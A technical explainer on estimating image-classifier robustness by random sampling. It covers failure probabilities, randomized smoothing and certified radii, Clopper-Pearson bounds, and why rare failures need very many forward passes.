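# Estimating classifier robustness by random sampling: why direct Monte Carlo is costly and how the cost is reduced

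## What is estimated: failure probabilities and certified radii

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, for instance a photograph to "cat", "dog" or "ship". It is robust to the degree that its answer stays the same when the input changes slightly. Most image classifiers are now neural networks, which are not very robust. Researchers have known since the mid-2010s that a change too small for a person to notice can flip a network's prediction. An input altered in this way is called an adversarial example.

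Most research on robustness concerns the worst case, meaning whether any adversarial example exists near a given input and how near the closest one lies. Another approach is to make small random changes to the input, run the network on each altered input and count how often the prediction changes. This Monte Carlo estimate only requires running the network, so it works for any architecture. Each run on an altered input is one forward pass, and a single original input can take a hundred thousand passes or more when changes of prediction are rare or when the count has to support a formal guarantee.

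### The failure probability

Take a colour photograph of a cat, 32 by 32 pixels, the format of CIFAR-10 (a standard collection of small labelled images). To the network f it is a list of 3,072 numbers, x₀. For each class the network computes a number, the logit, and it returns the class with the largest one. Suppose that the logit for "cat" is 7.1 on the clean photograph and that the runner-up, "dog", has 4.3. The gap between them measures how close the image is to a change of label, and the score function s turns it into a single number:

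s(x) = max over i ≠ c of (z_i(x) − z_c(x)),

where z_i(x) is the logit of class i and c is the original class, here "cat". On the clean photograph s is −2.8. Some random noise might lower the cat logit to 5.6 and raise the dog logit to 5.9, so that s becomes 0.3 and the label changes. A failure is any input with s(x) of 0 or more.

Next comes a perturbation distribution, a rule for drawing the random change ε. Two choices dominate the literature. One draws ε uniformly from a ball of fixed radius around the image, so that every change up to a certain size is equally likely. The other adds Gaussian noise, an independent normal error with standard deviation σ on each of the 3,072 numbers. The failure probability is then

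p = P(s(x₀ + ε) ≥ 0),

which is also the average, over all possible draws of ε, of an indicator that equals 1 when the label changes and 0 when it does not. Direct sampling replaces this average with one over N independent draws. If 100 of 10,000 noisy copies of the photograph lose the label "cat", the estimate of p is 0.01.

This formulation for neural networks goes back to *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018). The score function s can encode any property that can be checked with one forward pass, such as a wrong label. In ACAS Xu, a test problem in which a network steers an unmanned aircraft away from another aircraft, each of ten safety properties has its own s.

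They want p because of the limits of formal verification, which proves whether any violating input exists in a region. If one exists, verification doesn't show how common such inputs are. If none exists, a proof is often infeasible, because the problem is NP-hard and exact methods do not scale to networks of useful size. A maker of autonomous vehicles will almost certainly never have an object classifier that never fails, but it still has to decide whether the one it has is safe enough to use. It can do so by comparing p with an acceptable level of risk. A verified network has p = 0, although p = 0 still allows failures on a set of zero volume. Sampling cannot establish that p = 0, only that p lies below some small threshold with high confidence. A single failing draw, however, proves that a counterexample exists.

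### Probabilistic robustness in current benchmarks

Recent work calls the complement, 1 − p, probabilistic robustness. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, interprets it as a long-run frequency, the share of perturbations in an endless independent series that leave the prediction unchanged. Averaging over inputs as well as perturbations gives the probabilistic robustness of the whole classifier.

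*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison so far, covering 229 trained models on seven image datasets. It draws 100 random perturbations of each test image and reports both the average of 1 − p and the fraction of images for which 1 − p exceeds a threshold such as 0.99. It counts only images that the network classified correctly before perturbation, because otherwise a network that labels a cat as a dog both with and without noise would count as robust.

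The failure probability p depends heavily on the noise distribution. For an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, average probabilistic robustness at radius 0.08 was 76.19% under uniform noise, 61.88% under Gaussian noise and 60.98% under Laplace noise, all on the same images. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, object to all earlier definitions because the right distribution may be unknown in an application. They propose taking the lowest value of 1 − p over a set of admissible distributions. They prove that, averaged over inputs, this value lies between worst-case robustness and ordinary probabilistic robustness, and that it falls to the worst-case figure if the set includes distributions that put all their weight on a single point. In practice they search only mixtures of a limited number of Gaussians, so the minimum they find may be higher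 than the true one.

### Why a small p does not rule out an adversarial example

The same ResNet-18 experiments directly compare random noise with deliberate attack. The last column gives results for Auto-Attack, a strong standard combination of attack algorithms.

| How the network was trained | Accuracy on clean images | Average 1 − p, uniform noise, radius 0.03 | Accuracy under Auto-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
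| Ordinary training | 94.85% | 97.64% | 0.0% |
| Training on randomly perturbed images | 94.17% | 99.12% | 0.0% |
| Training on adversarial examples | 83.83% | 99.63% | 46.34% |

The ordinary network fails on about 2.4% of random perturbations, but the attack succeeds on essentially every image. Training on random noise cuts the failure rate on random perturbations to under 1% but doesn't make the network more robust to the attack.

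The two measures can move in opposite directions. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) describes a training method that gives less weight to the most extreme adversarial examples. Compared with standard adversarial training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it raised probabilistic robustness at the paper's largest noise scale from 77.03% to 80.62% but lowered accuracy under a gradient-based attack from 45.80% to 32.53%.

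Geometry accounts for much of this. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, start from a linear classifier, for which the failures near x₀ fill everything on the far side of a flat boundary. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the image across it, and under Gaussian noise that part is a single normal variable with standard deviation σ. If the noise crosses with probability p, the boundary must therefore lie at distance

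d = −σΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. Let the noise on the cat photograph have σ = 0.1 and let p be 0.01. Then d is about 0.23. A typical noisy copy, however, lies at distance σ√3072, about 5.54, from the original. Random noise spreads its length over thousands of directions, of which almost none matter, while an attacker can spend the whole perturbation on the one that does. That is how a 1% failure rate at distance 5.54 goes together with a failure more than twenty times closer. To push the flat boundary out to 0.5 at the same noise level, p would have to fall to roughly three in ten million.

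Real networks are not linear, so Ford and colleagues tested how well the formula holds for them. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the error rate reached 1% and searched for the nearest error with a gradient-based attack. For most images, on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models, the distance they found was close to the linear prediction. The adversarially trained model deviated most, and its errors were farther away than predicted.

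For a single image, the formula can also be badly wrong in the other direction, with errors much closer than it predicts. With σ = 0.08, 0.1% of the noisy copies of one panda photograph were classified as "miniature poodle", a rate that corresponds to a flat boundary at distance 0.246. An attack aimed at that class succeeded at distance 0.189, and an attack free to choose any wrong class succeeded at 0.024. The formula therefore describes a tendency and does not guarantee a distance for the clean image. Ford and colleagues do give a theorem that holds for every classifier, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. By this theorem, at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(p) of some error, but it does not bound the distance from the original photograph.

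### Randomized smoothing

The same kind of sampling can still give a guarantee against every small perturbation if we change the classifier. Randomized smoothing starts from a trained network f, the base classifier, and builds a smoothed classifier g from it. For an input x, g(x) is the class that f returns most often on x + ε, where ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The top-class probability p_A is the probability that f returns this class, and p_B is the probability of the runner-up. If f labels 99% of the noisy copies of the photograph x₀ "cat", then g(x₀) is "cat" and p_A is 0.99. If the most frequent class under noise is also the class that f gives the clean image, p_A is 1 − p.

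Others had proposed the construction and proved weaker guarantees for it before Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, established the exact one. For every perturbation δ whose Euclidean length is less than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

the smoothed classifier returns the same class at x + δ as at x. R is the certified radius. The theorem holds for any base classifier at all, and it remains true if one replaces p_A with a lower bound and p_B with an upper bound. Since the runner-up cannot have more than the remaining probability, 1 − p_A is always a valid upper bound on p_B. Substituting it gives the one-sided form that most implementations use:

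R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A), for p_A above 1/2.

The simplified, one-sided formula can give a much smaller radius when the remaining probability is spread over many classes. With p_A = 0.6 and p_B = 0.2, the two-sided formula gives 0.55σ and the one-sided formula gives 0.25σ. With p_A = 0.99 and a single competitor, the two formulas agree, and for the cat photograph at σ = 0.1 the radius is 0.23.

For a fixed perturbation δ, the proof for two classes identifies the least favourable base classifier. It assumes only that f returns the top class with probability at least p_A when the noise is centred on x. The class of g is unchanged at x + δ if f still returns it with probability above 1/2 when the noise is centred there. The least favourable classifier is the one that satisfies the assumption and has the lowest probability of returning the top class at x + δ. When the centre of the noise moves by δ, the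 ratio of the new density to the old one grows steadily in the direction of δ. By the reasoning of the Neyman-Pearson lemma, the classical result on the most powerful statistical test, the least favourable classifier therefore gives the top class to the points where this ratio is smallest, up to a total probability of p_A under the original noise. Those points form a half-space whose boundary is perpendicular to δ and lies at distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x.

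After the shift, this linear classifier returns the top class with probability

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ),

where ‖δ‖ is the length of δ. The expression exceeds 1/2 exactly when ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which is the theorem. For the photograph, with p_A = 0.99 and σ = 0.1, the guaranteed probability of "cat" is about 0.91 after a perturbation of length 0.1, about 0.63 after one of length 0.2, and 1/2 at 0.23.

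The proof also shows that no larger radius can be certified without knowing more about f. For any longer δ, the half-space classifier matches everything known about f, and its smoothed version changes class. The radius coincides with Ford and colleagues' distance to a flat boundary, −σΦ⁻¹(p), because the worst case for smoothing is a linear classifier. When f itself is linear, smoothing leaves it unchanged and R is its true distance to the boundary.

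For any other network, the radius applies only to g, so someone who deploys f without the noise has no guarantee. Cohen and colleagues point out that in high dimension Gaussian noise puts almost no probability near its centre. The base classifier could therefore answer "dog" on the clean photograph and on everything within 0.2 of it with almost no effect on p_A, which depends on noisy copies about 5.54 away. Zhao adds that although smoothing relies on random perturbations, it yields a safe distance, which is a worst-case quantity, and not a measurement of probabilistic robustness.

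### Estimates, bounds and certificates

Nobody can compute p or p_A exactly for a neural network of realistic size, so the quantities above have to be estimated from samples. An estimate is a number calculated from the samples that should lie near the true value. It comes with no stated probability of being too high or too low, and its typical error depends on the number of draws and on p. PRBench uses 100 draws per image. With that many draws, an image with a true p of 2% would show at most one failure, and so appear to meet a 1% limit, in about 40% of repetitions.

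A confidence bound is calculated by a rule that puts it on the correct side of the true value with probability at least 1 − α, where the error level α is fixed in advance. The usual rule for counts is the Clopper-Pearson bound. Suppose the classifier labels 9,900 of 10,000 noisy copies of the photograph "cat". The estimate of p_A is 0.99, and the Clopper-Pearson lower bound at α = 0.001 is about 0.9865.

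A certificate is a statement, deduced from a theorem, about every perturbation within some distance. Putting the estimate 0.99 into the smoothing formula gives a radius of 0.233, but this is only an estimate because p_A may well be smaller than 0.99. Using the lower bound on p_A instead gives a certified radius of about 0.221.

Cohen and colleagues' certification procedure follows this route. It uses 100 noisy copies to guess the top class, then 100,000 fresh copies to bound p_A from below, and it abstains if the bound does not exceed 1/2. Cohen and colleagues did not use Webb and colleagues' more efficient estimator because it appeared to them to lack the formal high-probability guarantees they needed for a bound.

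The probability 1 − α refers to the random draws made during certification. With α = 0.001, the procedure has at most a one in a thousand chance, for each image, of returning a radius within which g is not robust, so a test set of 10,000 images will have at most ten false certificates on average. Even with a correct certificate, the classifier may abstain in use, because g's prediction must also be estimated from a finite sample. A perturbation just inside the radius can bring the probability of "cat" so close to 1/2 that a prediction procedure with a controlled error rate mostly abstains.

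## Why counting failures needs so many samples

An estimate of p from random draws is itself random, and its typical error follows from a short calculation. Let I be the indicator of a changed label, whose average is p. Since I² = I, the average of I² is also p, so the variance of a single draw is p − p², or p(1 − p). Averaging N independent draws divides the variance by N:

variance of the estimate = p(1 − p)/N.

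For the cat photograph with p = 0.01 and N = 10,000, the standard deviation of the estimate is about 0.001, so the number of failures would be between 80 and 120 in most repeated experiments.

An error of 0.001 is tolerable when p is 0.01 and useless when p is one in a million. For rare failures the better measure is the relative error, the standard deviation divided by the true value:

relative error = √((1 − p)/(Np)).

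*Tight relative estimation in the mean of Bernoulli random variables* (Huber, 2022) solves for the number of samples N needed to estimate a failure probability p with relative error r, which gives N = (1 − p)/(r²p). At r = 0.1, N is about 100/p, so a failure probability of 0.01 takes about 10,000 samples and a probability of one in a million takes about 100 million.

The expected number of failures in N samples is Np, and for small p the relative error is close to one divided by the square root of that number. A relative error of 10% therefore requires about a hundred failures, however rare they are, and nearly all of the forward passes produce none. The same arithmetic applies to road tests of self-driving cars. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Safety-Critical Systems* cites a 2013 US rate of one fatal crash per 99 million miles, at which a hundred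 fatal crashes would take about ten billion miles.

With too few samples, direct sampling fails in a way that is easy to miss. Let p be one in ten million and draw a million noisy copies. The probability that none of them fails is

(1 − p)^N ≈ e^(−Np) = e^(−0.1), or about 90%.

With a million samples and a true failure probability p of one in ten million, the estimate is exactly 0 in about nine experiments out of ten. In the tenth it is at least one in a million, which is ten times p or more. The estimator is unbiased, because these outcomes average to p over many repetitions, but no single experiment can come near p. The usual standard error doesn't reveal the problem, because it is calculated from the observed fraction and is therefore 0 whenever the count is 0. For this reason Bai, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic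 Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation*, treat an estimate of 0 as a substantial error rather than a good approximation to a tiny number.

### Showing only that p is small

Often nobody needs the value of p, only assurance that it lies below some limit. A run without failures can then be informative. If the failure probability were q, a clean run of N draws would have probability (1 − q)^N. The upper confidence bound is the largest q for which this probability is still at least α:

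upper bound = 1 − α^(1/N) ≈ ln(1/α)/N.

This is the Clopper-Pearson bound for a count of zero. At α = 0.001 the logarithm is about 6.9, so a million clean samples show that p is below 6.9 in a million. If the true value is one in ten million, that bound is correct but 69 times too high. Showing that p is below one in a million takes 6.9 million clean samples, about a fourteenth of the number needed to estimate a p of that size to within 10%. The number of samples depends much less on α than on the limit on p, because α enters through a logarithm. Raising α to 0.05 reduces the requirement only to 3.0 million.

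Even a good classifier may fail this test, because every sample has to be clean. If p is one in ten million, a tenth of the limit, 6.9 million draws contain at least one failure in about half of all experiments. If p is one in a hundred million, the run is clean about 93% of the time. A tester can plan to allow one failure, which raises the number of draws to about 9.2 million and the chance that a classifier with p of one in ten million passes from 50% to 76%. However, the tester has to fix the number of draws beforehand. If the tester sees a failure and then adds draws until the bound looks good enough, the error level is no longer α, unless the procedure is a sequential test designed for repeated looks at the data.

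Even if none of PRBench's 100 draws for an image fails, the 95% upper bound on p is 2.95%. To support the 1% limit, a single image would need 299 draws without a failure at 95% confidence, or 688 at 99.9% confidence (α = 0.001).

The estimate and the bound both need a number of samples proportional to 1/p, and p can fall very quickly as a network improves. The next table shows how many samples are needed for a flat boundary under Gaussian noise, at several distances measured in multiples of σ.

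| Distance to the boundary | Failure probability p | Samples for 10% relative error | Clean samples needed to bound p at this value, α = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2σ | 0.023 | 4,300 | 301 |
| 3σ | 0.00135 | 74,000 | 5,100 |
| 4σ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.2 million | 218,000 |
| 5σ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 349 million | 24 million |
| 6σ | 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 101 billion | 7 billion |

Moving the boundary from 4σ to 5σ multiplies the number of samples needed by 110, and moving it from 5σ to 6σ multiplies it by another 290. Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues note in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* that the better a system performs its task, the harder it is to estimate its failure probability with confidence. Webb and colleagues used 10 billion direct samples to check their own estimator, but even that many would keep the relative error within 10% only for failure probabilities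 of 10⁻⁸ or higher.

### Why better statistics on the same counts cannot help much

Choosing N with the formula N = (1 − p)/(r²p) requires knowing p. Gajek, Niemiro and Pokarowski (2013) point out in *Optimal Monte Carlo integration with fixed relative precision* that no sample size fixed in advance can guarantee a given relative accuracy for every p. For any fixed N, p can be so small that N draws almost never contain a failure. The procedure then almost always returns the same estimate for this p as for one a thousand times smaller, and that estimate cannot be within 10% of both.

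The solution is to fix the number of failures instead of the number of draws. Dagum, Karp and colleagues (1995), in *An optimal algorithm for Monte Carlo estimation*, assume only that outcomes lie between 0 and 1. When each outcome is either a failure or not, their stopping rule keeps drawing until it reaches a preset number of failures k, then divides k by the number of draws. The expected number of draws is k/p, so the rule draws more samples when failures are rarer. By their analysis, a k of about 1,170 is enough to come within 10% of p with probability 95%.

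*An unbiased estimate for the probability of heads on a coin* (Huber, 2013) reduces the required number of failures to a little under 400 for 10% accuracy with 95% confidence. The method pairs each draw with an independent random number from the exponential distribution with mean 1, adds these numbers up until the k-th failure, and estimates p as k − 1 divided by the total. The ratio of this estimate to p has the same distribution for every p, so one can calculate the necessary k exactly without knowing p. At p = 0.01 the method takes 38,500 draws on average, compared with 37,550 for the best fixed N chosen with p already known and 116,700 for the rule of Dagum and colleagues. Raising the confidence to 99.9999% increases Huber's figure to 256,100. Narrowing the tolerance to 1% at 95% confidence increases it about a hundredfold, to 3.84 million.

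That the new method comes so close to the ideal fixed N suggests that there is little left to gain, and Dagum and colleagues proved as much up to a constant factor. Any procedure that observes only independent hits and misses, and that must come within a fraction r of p with probability at least 1 − α, needs on the order of

ln(1/α)/(r²p)

samples on average.

The proof turns an estimator into a test. A procedure that estimates p to within a factor of 1.1, and errs at most 2.5% of the time, could distinguish p = 1.00 × 10⁻⁶ from p = 0.83 × 10⁻⁶. These values differ by a factor of 1.21, so the test only has to check which side of their geometric midpoint the estimate falls on. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, distinguishes the two values with the fewest draws on average of any test with the same error probabilities. It keeps a running total of the logarithm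 of the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the data are under one value than under the other. A failure moves the total by 0.19 towards the larger value of p. A non-failure moves it by only 0.00000017 towards the smaller value, because non-failures are almost equally likely under both.

If the true value is 1.00 × 10⁻⁶, these movements nearly cancel, and the total drifts by about 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ per draw on average. The total must reach about 3.5 for the required confidence, which takes roughly 200 million draws on average. No procedure that estimates p to within a factor of 1.1 at this confidence can average fewer. In general, the drift per draw is proportional to r²p and the required total is proportional to ln(1/α), so the average number of draws is of order ln(1/α)/(r²p), as stated.

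The constant is known as well. Gajek and colleagues prove a lower bound on the number of samples that approaches 2 ln(1/α)/(r²p) when p, r and α are small, and they give a stopping rule whose average number of samples approaches the same value. The remaining room for improvement is for common failures. The two-stage method in Huber's 2022 paper is up to 1/(1 − p) times as fast as his earlier one. At a tolerance of 1% and an error level of one in a million, it is 3.48 times as fast when p = 0.9 and 1.62 times as fast when p = 0.5. When failures are rare, 1/(1 − p) is close to 1, so the method gains almost nothing.

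The lower bound applies only to procedures that draw from the original noise distribution and record just whether each draw fails. But a forward pass through a classifier computes all the logits, and therefore the score s(x). Direct sampling keeps only the sign of s, so a noisy photograph with s = −0.1 and one with s = −5 count equally as non-failures, although the first was much closer to changing its label. The gradient of s, which takes an additional backward pass, gives a direction in which failures become more likely. *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2022) uses the piecewise linear structure of many networks to search for the most probable failing inputs by integer programming, and then samples near them.

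Replacing the 0-or-1 outcome with a smoother quantity changes the bound itself. Dagum and colleagues also have a version for any quantity between 0 and 1, which Jones (2017), in *A New Approximation Scheme for Monte Carlo Applications*, restates. For mean μ and variance v, the necessary number of samples is of order

ln(1/α) · max(v, rμ)/(rμ)².

When each sample is a hit or a miss and hits are rare, v is almost equal to μ, and the expression reduces to the earlier one. If v is much smaller, the second term in the maximum is larger, and the number of samples needed falls to the order of ln(1/α)/(rμ). At a tolerance of 10%, this reduces the number of samples by a factor of up to about ten. The number still grows as 1/μ, so a tiny mean takes many samples to estimate even when the variance is low, if all we know otherwise is that the quantity lies between 0 and 1.

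Even without extra information, an easier question takes fewer samples. The zero-failure bound answers one such question. Another is whether p exceeds a limit that is far from its true value. If a quarter of the noisy copies fail and the limit is 1%, a few dozen draws are enough to show that p exceeds the limit.

### When direct sampling is good enough

Direct sampling needs few samples when failures are common. Estimating a failure probability of 0.1 with a 10% relative error takes 900 samples, and estimating one of 0.5 takes 100, which a graphics processor can run as a single batch. Direct sampling is also unbiased, easy to spread over many machines and free of tuning parameters, so a more complicated method is worth using only if it saves a lot of computation.

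Many images in a test set may have failure probabilities so small that estimating each one accurately would take too many samples. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (Wang, Webb and Rainforth, 2019) shows that estimating only the average over a large dataset avoids most of this difficulty. In practical networks, a small subset of non-robust inputs dominates the average, so large relative errors on the robust inputs hardly affect it. The errors on individual inputs are also independent and unbiased, so they cancel when there are many inputs. Wang, Webb and Rainforth found that a single noisy copy of each input is often enough for both evaluating and training a network. In that case, measuring this kind of robustness takes no more forward passes than measuring ordinary accuracy.

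A hypothetical test set of 10,000 images illustrates both effects. In this set, 9,000 images have p equal to one in a million and the other 1,000 have p = 0.236. The average is 0.0236, the same as for the ordinarily trained ResNet-18 under uniform noise. The 9,000 robust images contribute 0.004% of that average, so reporting 0 for all of them would not visibly change it.

The cancellation follows from the variance formula. Let P be the true average failure probability over M inputs, with C draws for each. The variance of the estimated average is at most P(1 − P)/(MC), so the estimate is at least as precise as one from MC draws that all have failure probability P. For M = 10,000, C = 1 and P = 0.0236, the relative standard error is at most 6.4% after 10,000 forward passes. With C = 100, it is at most 0.64%.

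Averaging over images has limits. If the average failure probability is one in a million, MC still needs about 100 million passes in total. The average also doesn't show which images are robust, or whether a particular image has p of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁹. The errors cancel only in the average. Estimating the fraction of images whose failure probability is below 1% requires a yes-or-no decision for each image, and errors in these decisions need not balance. With 100 draws per image and at most one failure allowed, an image with p = 0.5% is wrongly rejected only 9% of the time, far less often than one with p = 2% is wrongly accepted. The estimated fraction can be too high or too low depending on how many images lie on each side of the limit, and adding more images of the same kind does not remove the error.

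### The cost of a whole evaluation

When every input needs its own estimate, the total computing time is the number of inputs times the number of samples per input times the time for one forward pass. If a processor runs 10,000 forward passes a second through a small image classifier, and the test set has 10,000 images, then taking 100,000 samples per image, the number that Cohen and colleagues use for certification, requires a billion passes, or about 28 hours. Showing that p is below one in a million for every image, using runs with no failures, takes 80 days. Estimating a p of one in a million with a relative error of 10% for every image takes a trillion passes, or more than three years.

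These times are proportional to the computation in one forward pass, so a network that needs a hundred times as much would take almost four months instead of 28 hours. Testing several noise levels multiplies the total again, because each level defines a different failure probability. A joint guarantee adds much less computation. For all 10,000 statements to hold together with probability 0.999, it is enough to set the error level for each at 0.001/10,000, which raises the number of clean samples per image by a factor of only 2.3. Because the draws are independent, extra processors shorten the wait, but the total computation stays the same.

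### When is a rare-event estimator efficient?

Researchers who simulate rare events compare estimators by how much more computation they need as the event becomes rarer. Let Z be the output of a single sample, with mean p. In direct sampling, Z is the indicator I, and its relative error per sample is √((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches 0. An estimator has bounded relative error if the ratio of the variance of Z to p² stays below some constant however small p becomes. By Chebyshev's inequality, averaging N = Var(Z)/(αr²p²) samples is enough to keep the relative error within r with probability at least 1 − α. The number of samples needed for a given relative accuracy therefore stays bounded too.

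Few practical methods meet such a strict standard, and a weaker one, asymptotic efficiency, is more common. It requires that the logarithm of the average of Z², divided by the logarithm of p, approaches 2 as p goes to 0. No unbiased estimator can exceed this limit, because the average of Z² is never less than p². For direct sampling, the average of Z² is p, so the ratio is 1. An asymptotically efficient estimator may need more samples as p falls, but the number grows more slowly than any positive power of 1/p.

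Bai and colleagues argued in 2021 that both standards can be too strict because they rely on the variance. Chebyshev's inequality gives a sufficient condition for accuracy, but the bound is often loose. An outcome can be so improbable that it never occurs in any experiment, yet so extreme that it dominates the variance. For example, in a one-dimensional case like those Lam discusses, let X be a standard normal variable, and let failure mean that X is at least 4 or at most −6. The upper region has probability 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, and the lower one adds only 0.003% to that. An importance sampler draws X from a normal distribution centred at 4, where about half of the draws fail, and weights each failure by the ratio of the original density to the new one. With 10,000 draws, its estimate is typically within about 2% of p.

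By the variance criterion, however, this estimator is much worse than direct sampling. Its relative error per sample is about 14 million, compared with 178 for direct sampling, because the variance includes draws below −6, which would carry weights of more than 10¹³. The probability of such a draw is about 10⁻²³, so none will occur in practice.

Bai and colleagues therefore propose a criterion called probabilistic efficiency. It requires the estimate to have a small relative error with high probability, while the number of samples grows only moderately as p falls. Under standard conditions that cover many light-tailed problems, they prove that sampling around the most probable failure point is enough to meet this criterion, provided there is only one such point. The older criteria require the sampler to cover every important failure region. Finding all of these regions in high dimensions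 can take a prohibitive amount of computation, and this problem prompted their work.

The relaxed criterion is dangerous when the sampler misses an important region. If the lower region in the example began at −3 instead of −6, it would hold 98% of the failure probability. The same sampler, still centred at 4, would almost certainly draw nothing from it and would return an estimate 44 times too low. The error estimated from the scatter of its samples would still be about 2%. Lam warns that methods that choose their sampling distribution automatically can systematically underestimate the probability while their empirical error looks reassuringly small. Bai and colleagues offer probabilistic efficiency as a complement to the variance-based criteria, and consider the older criteria safer wherever it is feasible to find all the important regions.

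## How the number of samples limits a certified radius

In randomized smoothing, the certified radius depends on a lower bound on p_A. If the classifier is run on too few noisy copies, that bound stays well below the true value even when the classifier is very robust, so the certified radius is smaller than it could be.

### The CERTIFY procedure

Cohen and colleagues' four-step certification procedure, CERTIFY, takes as input the base classifier f, an image x, the noise level σ, the error level α and two sample sizes, n₀ (usually 100) and n (usually 100,000).

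1. Draw n₀ noisy copies of x, run f on each, and take the most frequent class as a guess at the top class.
2. Draw n new noisy copies and count how many of them f assigns to the guessed class. Call this count k.
3. Turn k into a lower bound on p_A with the Clopper-Pearson rule.
4. If the bound exceeds 1/2, return the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

The Clopper-Pearson lower bound is the value q that solves

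P(Bin(n, q) ≥ k) = α,

where Bin(n, q) is the number of successes in n independent draws that each succeed with probability q. If the true probability were below q, a count as high as k would have a probability below α. The bound therefore exceeds the true value in at most a fraction α of all runs, and this holds for every n, with no appeal to a normal approximation. If f labels 950 of 1,000 noisy copies of the cat photograph "cat", the bound at α = 0.001 is 0.925 and the radius is 1.44σ. Because k is a whole number, the actual error rate is usually a little below α, and a randomized version of the bound, which belongs to the next section, recovers that slack.

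The proof that CERTIFY is valid uses only the second sample. With probability at least 1 − α, the bound is at or below the true probability of the guessed class. If the bound also exceeds 1/2, the guessed class has more than half of the probability, so it must be the top class, and the smoothing theorem gives the radius. A wrong guess in step 1 does not affect this argument. If "dog" is the most common prediction among the 100 copies when "cat" has probability 0.6, the second count puts "dog" near 40% and the procedure abstains, so the photograph gets no certificate in that run. With a single rival class, a wrong guess occurs in about 2% of runs when p_A = 0.6 and in less than one in a million when p_A = 0.75. Cohen and colleagues observed that f usually puts most of its weight on one class, which is why they could make n₀ so small.

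### Why the class needs its own sample

The Clopper-Pearson guarantee applies to a class chosen before counting. Suppose "cat" and "dog" each have a probability of almost exactly 1/2. If the tester chooses "cat" in advance, the bound exceeds 1/2 in at most 0.1% of runs. If the tester instead bounds whichever class has the higher count, a run with unusually many cats or unusually many dogs produces a false bound, so the error rate doubles to about 0.2%.

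Using the same samples to choose a class and to bound its probability can at most double the chance of error. Only one class can receive more than half of the votes, and a class with a small true probability has almost no chance of doing so. A tester could therefore use one set of samples for both purposes and compute the bound at α/2. Drawing 100 extra samples to choose the class is simpler and adds only 0.1% to the standard 100,000.

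The decision to abstain does not need a separate sample. *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (2022) describes a general scheme with three rounds of sampling, for the candidate class, the abstention test and the certificate, and notes that the last two can share samples. CERTIFY works this way, since it uses a single bound for both.

At α = 0.001, the bound exceeds 1/2 when at least 66 of 100 copies agree, or 550 of 1,000, or about 50,490 of 100,000. More samples therefore let CERTIFY certify images whose p_A is only slightly above 1/2, but they don't help when p_A is below 1/2, even if the top class is far ahead of every other. With p_A = 0.45 and a runner-up at 0.10, the two-sided formula gives a radius of 0.58σ, while CERTIFY abstains because it uses the one-sided formula. Cohen and colleagues chose the one-sided formula because, in their experience,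 the remaining probability usually goes to one runner-up. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) argues that the two-sided radius is more accurate, especially at large σ, where the noise spreads the probability over more classes.

### The largest radius that n samples can certify

The best possible result is that all n copies agree. The equation for the Clopper-Pearson bound then reduces to qⁿ = α, so the bound is α^(1/n), and no image can receive a radius larger than

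R_max = σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

When all the samples agree, the zero-failure bound of the previous section applies to 1 − p_A. For example, if a classifier returns "cat" for every input, its smoothed version never changes its answer and its true radius is infinite, but 100,000 samples certify a radius of only 3.81σ at α = 0.001. The next table gives the largest radius that each number of samples can certify at this α, and the radius for an image on which exactly 95% of the noisy copies agree.

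| Samples n | Lower bound on p_A if all agree | Largest possible radius | Radius if 95% agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9333 | 1.50σ | 1.01σ |
| 1,000 | 0.99312 | 2.46σ | 1.44σ |
| 10,000 | 0.999309 | 3.20σ | 1.58σ |
| 100,000 | 0.9999309 | 3.81σ | 1.62σ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.99999309 | 4.35σ | 1.64σ |

Each tenfold increase in n raises the ceiling by less than the one before it, first by 0.96σ, then by 0.74σ, 0.61σ and 0.54σ. The tail of the normal distribution shrinks roughly as e^(−t²/2), so the ceiling grows only about as fast as √(2 ln n). A less strict error level helps little. With 100,000 samples, raising α from one in a million to 0.05 raises the ceiling from 3.64σ to 4.01σ.

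Cohen and colleagues state that certifying a radius of 4σ with 99.9% confidence takes about 100,000 samples. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) and *Accelerated Smoothing* (Bhardwaj, Kaushik and Gupta, 2024) repeat the figure. Cohen and colleagues' own formula requires about 218,000 clean samples, 2.2 times as many (see the 4σ row of the previous section's table). With 100,000 samples that all agree, the confidence in a radius of 4σ is only about 96%.

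The paper's results show this ceiling. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, the smoothed classifier was correct and certified at radius 0.75 for 25% of the test images, and at radius 1.0 for none, because the ceiling is 0.25 × 3.81, or 0.95. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs in a thousand classes, σ = 0.5 gave 29% at radius 1.5 and 0% at radius 2.0, where the ceiling is 1.91. The paper's summary table mistakenly lists 19% at radius 2.0 for σ = 0.5, which is impossible with 100,000 samples. The detailed table lists the 19% under σ = 1.

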